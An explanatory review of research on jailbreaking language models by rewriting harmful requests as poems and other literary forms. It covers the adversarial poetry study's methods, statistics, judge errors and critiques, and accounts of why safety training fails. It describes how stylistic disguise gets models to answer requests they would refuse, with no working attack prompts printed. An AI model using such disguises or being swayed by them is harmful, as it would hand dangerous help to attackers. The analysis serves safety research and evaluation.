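# Figurative and Ambiguous Language as a Way Around AI Safety Training

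## What figurative language could do to a safety-trained model

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. The companies that build these models train them to refuse requests that could do serious harm, such as a request for help with a weapon or a fraud. But some models that would refuse a harmful request in plain language answer it when it is written as a poem or an allegory. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models, which gave unsafe answers to about 8% of harmful requests in prose and 43% of the same requests in verse. Most measurements of this kind concern poems, metaphors and literary rewriting. Idioms, puns and misleading sentences work on a reader in different ways, so whether they have any such effect is a separate question.

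### Figures of speech and ambiguous sentences

Figurative language is wording whose intended meaning differs from its literal meaning. The best-studied kind is metaphor, which Flusberg and Matlock (2026) define in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science as talking or thinking about one thing in terms of another. In "swimming in debt", researchers call owing money the target, because it is the thing meant, and swimming the source, because it supplies the words.

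An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words, such as "spill the beans" for revealing a secret. Flusberg and Matlock count this phrase as a dead metaphor because its meaning is now too far from its literal origin. Readers therefore have to know an idiom already, whereas they can often work out a new metaphor on the spot. A euphemism replaces a blunt expression with a milder one, such as "passed away" for "died".

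Ambiguous wording has more than one legitimate meaning, and unlike in figurative language, every meaning may be literal. In lexical ambiguity, a single word has several meanings, such as "bat," which can mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Figurative and ambiguous language can overlap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) lists "kick the bucket" as arguably ambiguous, since the phrase can mean dying or literally kicking a bucket. An ambiguous word need not cause confusion. In "I want to see you duck," the grammar rules out the bird. A pun depends on both meanings at once, as in the last joke of Shakespeare's Mercutio: "Ask for me tomorrow and you shall find me a grave man."

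A garden-path sentence is temporarily ambiguous because its opening suggests a structure that a later word shows to be wrong. Wagers and Dillon (2025), in their entry on sentence processing for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, give the example "The butter melted in the pan was starting to burn." Most readers take "melted" as the main verb until they reach "was", then have to reinterpret the sentence as being about butter that somebody melted. By the end, the sentence has only one meaning, and it is literal. If such a sentence ever got a harmful request past a model, it would have to work differently from a metaphor, which never names the harmful thing.

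### How models come to refuse, and how researchers count the failures

A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and safety training teaches it to refuse some of them. Typically, people or another model compare possible answers to the same prompt, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal. The model learns from these examples and has to apply what it learned to requests unlike any of them.

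Developers can add classifiers as a second layer of protection. These are separate models that screen the user's prompt or the main model's answer for harmful content. They are often smaller and cheaper to run than the main model, and figurative language may hide harmful content from them even when the main model recognizes it.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its safety training should make it refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, which later papers on the subject routinely cite, put it in terms of two prompts: the attacker wants an answer to a forbidden request and submits an altered version of it. The usual score is the attack success rate:

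$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of answers judged unsafe}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

If 30 of 200 answers are unsafe, the unsafe rate is 15%. A large test yields tens of thousands of answers, so language models called judge models label most of them as safe or unsafe. Bisconti and colleagues had three judge models vote on each answer, sent uncertain cases to people, and checked the votes against 2,100 human labels on 600 answers.

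Two such rates are hard to compare, and the first reason Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give in *Comparison requires valid measurement* is the number of attempts. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on one try, it succeeds at least once in *K* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A prompt that works one time in a hundred therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. When they sampled 50 answers to each of 160 requests from an older Llama 2 model, with no jailbreak, they obtained at least one "success" on 83% of the requests. Some of these requests, such as one for tips on adult dating apps, were hardly harmful. Bisconti and colleagues tried each prompt once, so their gap between prose and verse does not come from repetition.

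The other difficulty is the judge. Write α for the true share of unsafe answers, TPR for the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The rate that a study can expect to report is then

$$\text{expected rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems each give unsafe answers half the time, and a judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge overcounts unsafe answers from one system and undercounts them from the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The same kind of error could distort a comparison of prose and verse prompts. Poems may draw ornate, indirect answers, and a judge that misreads such answers could overstate or understate how often they are unsafe.

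### Understanding and refusing

A disguised request helps an attacker only if the model recovers the hidden meaning and still does not refuse. "Recovers" here can mean only that the model interprets the request well enough to supply what the user wants, without implying anything about its internal processes.

Bisconti and colleagues print a harmless stand-in for their test poems. It describes a baker's secret oven and ends with a request for the method of making a layered cake. Suppose a developer had trained a model never to give out cake recipes, and somebody sent it this poem.

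The model may recognize the poem as a request for a recipe and decline, which is safe and is the intended result of safety training. Or it may recognize the request and write out the recipe in numbered steps, which is the only harmful outcome of the four.

The model may also fail to recognize the hidden request but decline anyway, perhaps because the prompt looks odd. It gives no recipe, so the outcome is safe for this request, but only by luck. A model that refuses prompts for looking odd will also refuse many harmless poetic ones, and it may lose this protection after an upgrade that improves its reading. Finally, the model may fail to recognize the request and answer with remarks on the imagery of heat and patience. That answer is useless to the attacker, like the bath bomb instructions that Wei and colleagues imagine as a reply to someone who asked about a bomb.

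The attack success rate groups three of these four outcomes together. Under the rules of Bisconti and colleagues, a vague comment that a poem describes some process metaphorically counts as safe, just as a refusal does. This is sensible for measuring danger, but it makes it hard to tell why a model was safe. Some smaller models did better on the poems than larger ones from the same company. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may have failed to decode the request, or may have fallen back on refusal when a prompt confused them. They add that neither explanation has been properly tested.

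Wei and colleagues used a finer scheme. They sorted answers by hand into refusals, on-topic answers to the forbidden request, and unclear cases, which include answers from a model that had not understood the request. The third class matters for their results on requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits that looks like gibberish to a person. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of two OpenAI models, gave a harmful answer to 3% of these requests, so a two-way count would have made it look 97% safe. But it refused only 6%, and the remaining 91% were unclear, mostly, it seems, because the model could not read the text. GPT-4 could read it, and was less safe on this one kind of prompt, refusing 66% of the requests and answering 34%. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) has a similar third class. Answers that become repetitive, or that the judge cannot settle,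 stay in the total but count neither as refusals nor as harmful help.

A model might understand what a poem asks for without recognizing that it is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this recognition in models' internal states, the numbers they compute as they read. Comparing these states for harmful and harmless requests revealed one pattern that tracks harmfulness and another that tracks refusal. In a forum post with the same title, the team reports evidence that the two differ. When models were asked whether a harmless request could cause harm, strengthening the harmfulness pattern changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal pattern generally left the answer at "No", even though the same change makes models decline requests. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal pattern but left the harmfulness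 pattern strong.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined successful prompts from three known attacks on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. An attack that gave the model a persona to play suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. One that disguised the request as computer code suppressed both. One that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, which is puzzling because these prompts succeeded. The harm signal also returned while the model was writing its answer, strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for the code attack, but too late to change the outcome. None of the three attacks used verse or metaphor. The rewording attack is the closest, and if literary prompts work the same way, a model may answer them because it did not register the request as harmful when it read the prompt.

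### The two failure types

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why a safety-trained model might understand a harmful request but fail to refuse it, and most papers on the subject still start from those reasons.

They called the first mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model has abilities that its safety training never addressed. A prompt that pretraining covers but safety training doesn't gets a competent answer and no refusal. Their clearest example was Base64. GPT-4 had evidently learned the encoding in pretraining, and its safety training probably contained no requests written in it. They also mention much milder disguises, such as replacing "steal" with "pilfer", which is close to a euphemism. Poetry fits this account well. Verse of every period is easy to find in the kind of text models learn from, while Bisconti and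 colleagues suppose that the examples used to teach refusals are mostly plain prose.

The second type, competing objectives, arises from what the training rewards. Developers want a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The method used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, penalises drifting from the original model and rewards predicting ordinary text, so even during safety training refusal is never the only thing that counts. Wei and colleagues tested the idea with instructions about the form of an answer that left little room for a refusal. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of their prompts with these instructions, and to 0% when they inverted the instructions.

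Those figures come from testing 2023 systems on 32 requests, drawn from material that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models. The systems are long out of date, so the figures no longer show current risk. The two explanations have lasted better, although Wei and colleagues could not see how the companies had trained their models and describe their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats them as a prominent hypothesis about something researchers do not understand well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates mismatched generalisation in terms of data quantity. Safety training uses relatively little data, so models tend to overfit to the patterns in it.

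The two types of failure call for different remedies. If harmful requests written as poems succeed because safety training contained no poems, a developer can add some, but a similar approach to role play had mixed results. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role play, resisted every role-play attack they tried. However, it also refused a harmless control prompt in the same format, and at least one other attack still worked for each of the 32 requests tested. Adding examples does not resolve a conflict between training objectives. A classifier weaker than the model also helps little against a disguised request it cannot interpret, so Wei and colleagues argue that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they guard.

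A literary prompt can trigger both failures at once, because it changes the wording and often also sets a task that a helpful model would ordinarily carry out, such as explaining an allegory or analysing a tale. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) designed the test prompts in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* to combine the two, using metaphorical or allegorical language to exploit one weakness and a demanding piece of interpretation to exploit the other. They want a model to refuse because it understands what the user is after, and they suspect that many models react to familiar phrasing instead. A high attack success rate on such prompts fits that suspicion, but it fits equally well with a model that understood the request and put the literary exercise first. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing prompts that use only the figurative wording with prompts that set only the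 exercise.

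## Harmful requests rewritten as poems

The poetry experiment by Bisconti and colleagues tests whether models that refuse a harmful request in prose will answer the same request in verse. Most of the 25 models answered far more often when the request was in verse, although the paper's own tables support some of its further claims less well. The experiment does not separate the effect of figurative wording from that of the literary exercise that often comes with it.

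The paper appeared in November 2025, and the team revised it in January 2026. The headline figures seem to have stayed the same, since a December critique, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025), cites the same ones as the revision. The revised text is untidy, though. Its introduction lists two of the three judge models only as "placeholder", and one passage gives 45–55% for the Claude models on the handwritten poems, while the table gives 45%, 35% and 10%. The tables are more reliable because their rows average to the stated totals.

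### Twenty poems by hand and 1,200 by machine

Bisconti and colleagues used two sets of poems. The first consists of 20 poems they wrote themselves in English and Italian. In the table of results, seven of these concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six concern computer intrusion, four concern AI systems escaping human control, and three concern the manipulation of people. As the cake poem suggests, a competent reader can tell what the writer of these poems wants.

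The second set started from AILuminate, a publicly available safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It has 1,200 harmful prompts spread evenly over 12 kinds of hazard, from defamation to weapons. Half are written as if the user had relevant skills, and half as if they had none. The language model DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into English verse in a single pass, using five of the handwritten poems as examples of style. It was instructed to keep the purpose and the kind of hazard without making the request more harmful. The team then threw out the poems whose hazard category had changed, fewer than 1% of the total.

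Every model received the 1,200 prompts in both prose and verse, which produced about 60,000 answers. Each prompt was a single message, and the models ran with their providers' default safety settings. The models came from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral AI, Meta, xAI and Moonshot AI. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover newer models.

Only the machine-made set can show the effect of verse, because each of its poems has a prose version with a success rate to compare against. Bisconti and colleagues report no prose results for the 20 handwritten poems. Those poems succeeded 62% of the time, but readers can't tell from the paper how much lower the rate would have been for the same requests in plain prose.

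### How far verse raised the rate of unsafe answers

The 62% corresponds to 310 unsafe answers out of 500. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to all 20 handwritten poems and GPT-5-nano to none. Federico Pierucci, a co-author, told the German broadcaster DW that the poems' success rate was surprisingly high. The most effective poem worked on 84% of the models and the least effective on 24%. The six poems on computer intrusion had an average success rate of 78%, compared with 53% for the seven on weapons. Because there is no prose baseline, this difference could mean that verse works better for hacking requests or that models are less strict about hacking in any form.

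On the benchmark, the unsafe rate rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse. The averages for each provider are far apart. Anthropic's went from 2.11% to 5.24%, and DeepSeek's from 9.90% to 72.04%. Rounded, and ordered by the result in verse, they are:

| Provider | Models tested | Prose, % unsafe | Verse, % unsafe | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1.8 | 8.7 | 7 |
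| xAI | 2 | 11.9 | 35.0 | 23 |
| Meta | 2 | 8.3 | 46.5 | 38 |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6.1 | 52.2 | 46 |
| Qwen | 2 | 6.3 | 62.2 | 56 |
| Google | 3 | 8.9 | 65.8 | 57 |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 21.9 | 70.7 | 49 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 9.9 | 72.0 | 62 |
| All models | 25 | 8.1 | 43.1 | 35 |

Qwen and Moonshot AI had lower unsafe rates than xAI on the plain prompts but much higher rates on the poems, so a low rate on one did not guarantee a low rate on the other. The unsafe rate rose by at least 24 percentage points in all 12 hazard categories. The rise was smallest for sexual content and largest for requests that invade somebody's privacy, where the rate went from 8% to 53%.

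The abstract's most quoted claim is that verse made attacks "up to 18 times" more successful. That figure comes from one model, Qwen3-Max, which gave unsafe answers to 2.93% of the prose prompts and 55.44% of the poems, a ratio of nearly 19. Such ratios depend heavily on how low the prose rate is. The open model gpt-oss-120b has the next highest ratio, about 11, although its rate rose by only eight points, from 0.82% to 8.94%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest rise, 68 points, but its ratio is below nine. Across all the models, the ratio is a little over five.

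One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave unsafe answers less often to poems (0.60%, or roughly seven prompts) than to prose (2.27%, or roughly 27). The difference is too large to put down to chance, but without harmless poems for comparison it is impossible to tell whether Haiku recognised the harm or was wary of verse in general. Either way, Haiku is an exception to the paper's statement that every kind of model it tested became less safe in verse.

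Two other statements in the paper are too strong. The conclusion says that a small change of style can cut refusal rates "by an order of magnitude", or tenfold. The tables count safe answers, which include more than refusals, and on the benchmark these fell from 92% to 57% on average. For DeepSeek-V3.1 they fell from 91% to 23%, a severe drop but only about fourfold. Bisconti and colleagues also divide the models into two distinct groups based on the handwritten poems, one robust and the other almost defenceless. The larger test gives less support to that division. Seven models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 10% of the machine-made poems, and eleven did so for more than 64%, but the other seven were spread between 23% and 55%.

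### Do smaller models resist better?

Bisconti and colleagues write that smaller models consistently refused more often than larger ones from the same provider. Their main example is the GPT-5 family, where GPT-5 gave unsafe responses to two of the 20 handwritten poems (10%), GPT-5-mini to one (5%) and GPT-5-nano to none.

Numbers this small say little about the rate a model would show on a longer test. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *p̂* on *n* prompts, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

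$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Two failures in 20 give an interval from about 3% to 30%, and no failures in 20 give an interval from 0% to about 16%, so the two overlap heavily. If GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano were equally resistant, and exactly one of them failed on each of two poems, both failures would fall on the same model half the time by chance. The interval formula also assumes that the poems are a random sample of possible poems, but they were hand-picked, so the real uncertainty is even greater.

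The 1,200 machine-made poems give much tighter estimates. GPT-5 failed on 6.1% of them, with an interval of about 5% to 8%, and GPT-5-nano on 1.5%, with an interval of about 1% to 2%. So the pattern within this family is real. It does not hold across the other families:

| Larger model | Smaller model | Handwritten poems, % unsafe (larger / smaller) | Machine-made poems, % unsafe (larger / smaller) |
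|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | 10 / 0 | 6.1 / 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 / 10 | 5.5 / 0.6 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral Small 3.2 | 85 / 80 | 69.4 / 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100 / 75 | 66.7 / 64.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Scout | 70 / 70 | 43.4 / 49.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-32B | 90 / 70 | 55.4 / 69.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 50 / 65 | 8.9 / 23.3 |

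The clearest counterexample is gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI named for their size in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The smaller one did worse on both sets, and its unsafe rate on the machine-made poems was more than twice as high. Whatever protects GPT-5-nano therefore does not protect every small OpenAI model. The 20 handwritten poems gave a misleading result for Qwen, whose smaller model looked safer on them but was clearly less safe on the larger, machine-made set. For Gemini, the large gap on the handwritten poems shrinks to two points on the machine-made ones, which is within the margin of error.

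The Claude result supports the claim less than the table suggests. Haiku 4.5 is from a newer generation than Opus 4.1, so better safety training could explain its lead. Sonnet 4.5, which sits between Haiku and Opus in Anthropic's range, did worst of the three at 9.7%. Bisconti and colleagues mention Grok as another family that follows the trend, but Grok 4 Fast, presumably the lighter model, did slightly worse than Grok 4 on both sets. (For Claude, Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini, the order of size is a guess from product names and prices, because the companies do not publish it.)

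The same paper has better support for its remark that a model's provider predicts its vulnerability better than its size does, but models from one provider can still differ widely. Moonshot's Kimi K2 gave unsafe answers to 65% of the machine-made poems, while Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of the same model trained to reason at length before it answers, did so for 39%. The two are the same size, so the difference has to come from something else, most likely their training. The suggestion that small models are safe because they cannot decode a poem may hold for GPT-5-nano, but gpt-oss-20b evidently decoded enough of the poems to give unsafe answers to nearly a quarter of them.

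### How the poems were chosen and rewritten

The heading of the results table for the handwritten poems is "Top 20", which suggests they came from a larger pool. Bisconti and colleagues say they wrote the poems without a particular model in mind, but they do not say how many they wrote or whether they first tried them on some of the models. If they kept the poems that had worked, the 62% success rate would reflect a good attacker's best poems, and a poem picked at random would do worse.

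That figure may still be the one a developer should worry about, since an attacker would also keep the poems that work. Claude Opus 4.1 gave unsafe answers to 5% of the machine-made poems but to seven of the 20 handwritten ones, for which the confidence interval runs from about 18% to 57%. Sampling error does not explain this gap, but selection, the topics or better writing might. For all three Claude models together, the rate was 5% on the machine-made poems and 30% on the handwritten ones. The low benchmark figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore not an upper limit on how often a determined writer could get unsafe answers from their models.

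The machine-made set avoids this kind of selection because DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the whole benchmark. But one model wrote every poem from one set of instructions. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge this and add that human poets or other generators might produce different results. The check on the rewriting was also fairly coarse. A poem could stay in the right hazard category but contain a vaguer or more specific request than the original prompt, and either change could alter how often models answer.

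Style may also not have been the only thing that changed. Bisconti and colleagues describe verse as the sole manipulation, with no extra effort to disguise the request. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), a later study of which features of a poem matter, also had DeepSeek-R1 turn AILuminate into verse, but with instructions to mask the request. Masking is more than a change of style, since a writer can also do it in prose. Even under the original study's milder instructions, the model copied the handwritten poems' imagery and general layout as well as their line breaks. The 35-point rise therefore measures the combined effect of these features, not the separate effects of rhythm or metaphor.

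### What counted as unsafe, and who decided

The judges marked an answer as unsafe if it gave instructions, technical details or useful advice for doing harm, or if it showed "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request. An answer that agreed to help but offered nothing usable therefore counted as unsafe. The tables do not separate such answers from working instructions, so the 43% figure does not measure how many poems would have helped someone commit a crime.

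A broad rule applies to both prose and verse, so it does not by itself create a gap between them. It could still widen a gap if poems get more answers that go along with the request but contain no harmful information.

Bisconti and colleagues call their labelling conservative, citing as evidence that they found 8% of answers to the plain prompts unsafe, whereas MLCommons reported about 20% in its own tests. But they also say that they cannot fully reproduce the MLCommons evaluator, and differences between the models tested could also explain the gap. Their comparison of verse with other jailbreaks has the same weakness. Verse raised their unsafe rate by 35 points, to 43%, while the techniques that MLCommons tried raised its rate by about 20 points, to 40%. That puts poetry in the same range as established methods. *Fooling AI with poetry* (Irish Times, 2026) likewise described it as one of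 many ways past the guardrails.

All three judges, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, were also among the 25 models tested, and DeepSeek-R1 had written the machine-made poems. Queiroz calls this a risk of "algorithmic circularity". The flaw was avoidable, but it is easy to check whether self-serving verdicts affected the result. Without the three judges, the average for the remaining 22 models is 8.3% in prose and 43.7% in verse, practically the same as for all 25.

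A mistake that all three judges share would be more serious, for example if they tended to misread answers to poems as harmful. The formula for the expected rate shows how bad the mistake would have to be. Suppose that verse made no difference, so that the true share of unsafe answers was 8% for poems too, and that the judges caught every one of them. To arrive at 43%, they would need a false-positive rate (FPR) that satisfies

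$$0.43 = 1\cdot 0.08 + \text{FPR}\cdot 0.92$$

which gives about 0.38. They would have to flag 38% of all the safe answers to poems, and more if they missed any unsafe ones. People labelled 600 of the answers, a sample that covered both kinds of prompt, and Bisconti and colleagues describe the agreement between people and judges as strong. An error of that size could hardly have escaped them. A smaller one might have. If the judges wrongly flagged 10% of the safe answers to poems, the true rate for verse would be about 37%. The authors themselves note that language models used as judges tend to overstate how many answers are unsafe. That is a reason to treat 43% as approximate, but it leaves most of the difference between prose and verse in place.

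### Criticism and attempts to repeat the result

The team has withheld its handwritten attack poems because it considers them dangerous to release. The security specialist Bruce Schneier disagreed in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, and said that the researchers should release their data. The usual argument for caution is that the poems work on models that anyone can use. But withholding them keeps outsiders from reading them, which could settle the doubts about selection. The team could also let other researchers test the poems under an agreement not to publish them.

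Queiroz, a scholar of arts and linguistics in Brazil, accepts that the effect is robust but finds the paper's account of it insufficient. The paper treats "poetry" as a single category, without varying metre, rhyme, line breaks or figures of speech, or controlling for how unusual or complex the vocabulary is. A reader therefore cannot tell whether models respond to verse or just to unusual language. Icaro Lab, the research group behind the study, has suggested in a passage Queiroz quotes that safety mechanisms are like alarms placed in certain regions of a model's internal map, and that a poem takes a route that misses them. This is still a conjecture, because the study looked only at what the models wrote. Queiroz also complains that the paper lacks results for individual models and kinds of risk, but the current version has tables of both.

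Queiroz also points to a harsher article on the website Pivot to AI, whose title dismisses the paper as "chatbot-made marketing". Icaro Lab does have a commercial side, since it links Sapienza University of Rome with DexAI, an AI safety company, and several of the authors list both affiliations. The leftover placeholders also hurt the paper's reputation. Neither the commercial link nor the placeholders explain a fivefold difference between two versions of the same prompts, but they make replication by an unconnected group more valuable.

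No such replication seems to have appeared yet. The closest is *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, which tested Qwen3-14B, a model not among the original 25. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 125 of 1,197 prompts in prose (10%) and 563 of 1,200 in verse (47%), a gap about as large as the original average. The benchmark and the rewriter, DeepSeek-R1, were the same, so this extends the finding to another model but doesn't test whether it depends on DeepSeek-R1's style of poetry. Galisai and colleagues used a newer DeepSeek model to rewrite the same prompts in other literary forms, but Galisai also co-wrote the poetry study.

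Evidence from languages other than English is scarcer still. Italian appears only among the 20 handwritten poems, and the table of results for individual poems lists their topics but not their languages. Queiroz argues for tests in Portuguese, which has some 260 million speakers and strong traditions of sung and improvised verse. Nobody knows whether models would be easier to fool in Portuguese, because they may have seen fewer examples of refusals in it, or harder to fool, because they may be worse at reading its poetry.

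Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary rewording, without poems, in an independent study, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They gave five models 370 harmful requests in their original wording and in four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Six of the 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the original showed a statistically significant difference, and the rewording made a model less safe in only one of those six. This suggests that changing the wording is not enough by itself to defeat safety training. The test could have missed small effects, but probably not one as large as the poetry result.

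Still, between 5% and 13% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in their original wording and an unsafe one in at least one of the other forms. Random variation between runs does not explain this, because when Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models, no request that got a safe answer the first time later got an unsafe one. Rewording also made some unsafe answers safe, so the changes largely cancelled out in the averages, whereas verse raised nearly all the averages.

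Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhou and colleagues found that indirect questions lowered its unsafe rate from 15% to 7%, while Bisconti and colleagues found that verse raised it from 10% to 67%. The studies used different prompts and judges. Zhou and colleagues also counted an answer as unsafe only if its harmful content was of practical use, and they cut answers off after 256 tokens (fragments of words), which may have hidden later harmful content. Those choices would tend to lower all of their rates, including the one for the original wording, so they do not easily explain why indirect questions made the model safer and verse made it much less safe.

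## Other literary styles and newer models

In April 2026 Galisai and colleagues, whose group also ran the poetry study, published results for five literary forms other than verse. The 31 models they tested gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of harmful requests in the original wording and to about 55% of the same kinds of request rewritten in these forms. But each rewritten prompt also asked the model to interpret a difficult text, so the increase does not measure the effect of style alone, let alone the effect of metaphor.

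### Five ways of rewriting a request

The benchmark starts from AILuminate, the collection of harmful prompts that the poetry study also used. A newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rewrote the prompts in five styles, under instructions to keep the harmful goal and the type of hazard. The styles are a science-fiction tale, bureaucratic prose, a fragmentary text that the reader must piece together, a theological debate in archaic language, and a rambling memoir. The benchmark contains 7,047 items, but the percentages in the results suggest that each model answered only about 700 rewritten prompts.

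The theological style, which uses archaic religious vocabulary, worked best, at 64.68%. The memoir style worked least well, at 36.83%, which is still nearly ten times the rate for the original prompts. Safety training probably included few examples of refusing requests that read like a medieval disputation or a stream-of-consciousness memoir. The success of archaic language therefore fits mismatched generalisation, but a style's rarity in safety training does not by itself predict which style will work best.

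In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) reported a 71.3% success rate for handwritten stories across 26 models. According to one table's caption, however, that figure is for the ten most successful of their 40 stories.

The benchmark paper gives the overall rate for the rewritten prompts as 55.75% in the abstract and summary table but 55.14% in the text, so the gap between original and rewritten prompts is either 51.9 or 51.3 points. The top of the range is 65.0% in the abstract and 64.68% in the text. The two overall rates probably come from different ways of averaging. The mean of the 31 models' rates is 55.75%, and pooling all the answers would give a slightly different number if some models had more usable answers than others. The list of models includes GPT-5.4 nano, but the results have MiniMax M2.7 in its place. These discrepancies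 don't change the finding, but anyone who quotes the benchmark should say which overall rate they are using.

### Differences between companies

Anthropic's models had the lowest rate on the rewritten prompts, 16.73%. The table below gives plain averages of the rates for individual models, with each company's best and worst result.

| Provider | Models tested | Average, % unsafe | Lowest, % unsafe | Highest, % unsafe |
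|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 17 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 25.5 |
| MiniMax | 1 | 29 | M2.7, 29.2 | M2.7, 29.2 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 42 | GPT-5.4 mini, 22.5 | gpt-oss-20b, 59.5 |
| Qwen | 5 | 42 | Qwen 3.5 27B, 29.3 | Qwen 3 Max Thinking, 63.8 |
| Meta | 2 | 63 | Llama 4 Scout, 61.5 | Llama 4 Maverick, 63.6 |
| xAI | 2 | 66 | Grok 4.1 Fast, 54.2 | Grok 4.20, 77.2 |
| ByteDance | 3 | 67 | Seed 2.0 Lite, 62.5 | Seed 2.0 Mini, 72.0 |
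| Mistral AI | 2 | 73 | Mistral Small, 65.2 | Mistral Large, 79.8 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 74 | DeepSeek R1, 72.6 | DeepSeek V3.2, 74.5 |
| Z.ai | 2 | 74 | GLM 5.1, 72.3 | GLM 5 Turbo, 75.3 |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | 74 | Kimi K2.5, 74.1 | Kimi K2.5, 74.1 |
| Google | 4 | 75 | Gemma 4 31B, 68.4 | Gemini 3 Flash, 81.0 |

OpenAI's average combines 26% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini with 58% for its two open models, which anyone can download and run. The smaller model was sometimes safer, as with GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral Small, but Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, did worst of the company's three. It is also the oldest of them, so its result may have more to do with age than size.

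Results on plain requests did not predict this ranking. The rate of unsafe answers rose by 72.5 percentage points for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the most of any company, and by 14 for Anthropic's models, the least. Subtracting these increases from the final rates gives about 2% for Kimi and about 3% for Anthropic on the original prompts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers to the rewritten requests about weapons of mass destruction. Each model seems to have answered only about 45 of these, so the Wilson interval for its rate of unsafe answers still extends to 8%. Most other models did badly on the same requests, and the average rate of unsafe answers was 57%, slightly above the averages for the benchmark's two other groups of risks. One of those groups, "cyber offence", consists of requests that violate intellectual property or privacy, so its 56% average is little evidence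 of how models handle requests about computer intrusion. The other, "harmful manipulation", covers nearly everything else, including violent crime and pornography.

### Style and task together

All the rewritten prompts combine an unusual style with an interpretive exercise, and Galisai and colleagues did not test either one alone. Comparing the theological debate with the memoir does not isolate the effect of vocabulary either, because the two styles set different exercises. A model might behave differently when asked to settle a debate than when asked to analyse a narrator, even if both texts were in plain modern English.

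The poetry study offers a rough comparison, since its machine-made poems came from the same collection of prompts and were not built around a scholarly exercise. Five models took part in both tests:

| Model | Machine-made poems, % unsafe | Five styles with an exercise, % unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 25.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.9 | 55.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.3 | 59.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.4 | 63.6 |
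| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6 | 61.5 |

Resistance fell most in the three models that had best resisted verse. The exercise may add a pressure that verse lacks, these five styles may be harder to see through than verse, or DeepSeek-V3.2 may disguise requests better than the older model that wrote the poems. The comparison does not show which explanation is right, but it does help explain why Haiku 4.5 had been safer on poems than on prose. If Haiku could recognise a harmful aim in any wording, it should have done well here too. Its result on the poems looks more like wariness of verse, or a skill that does not extend to other forms.

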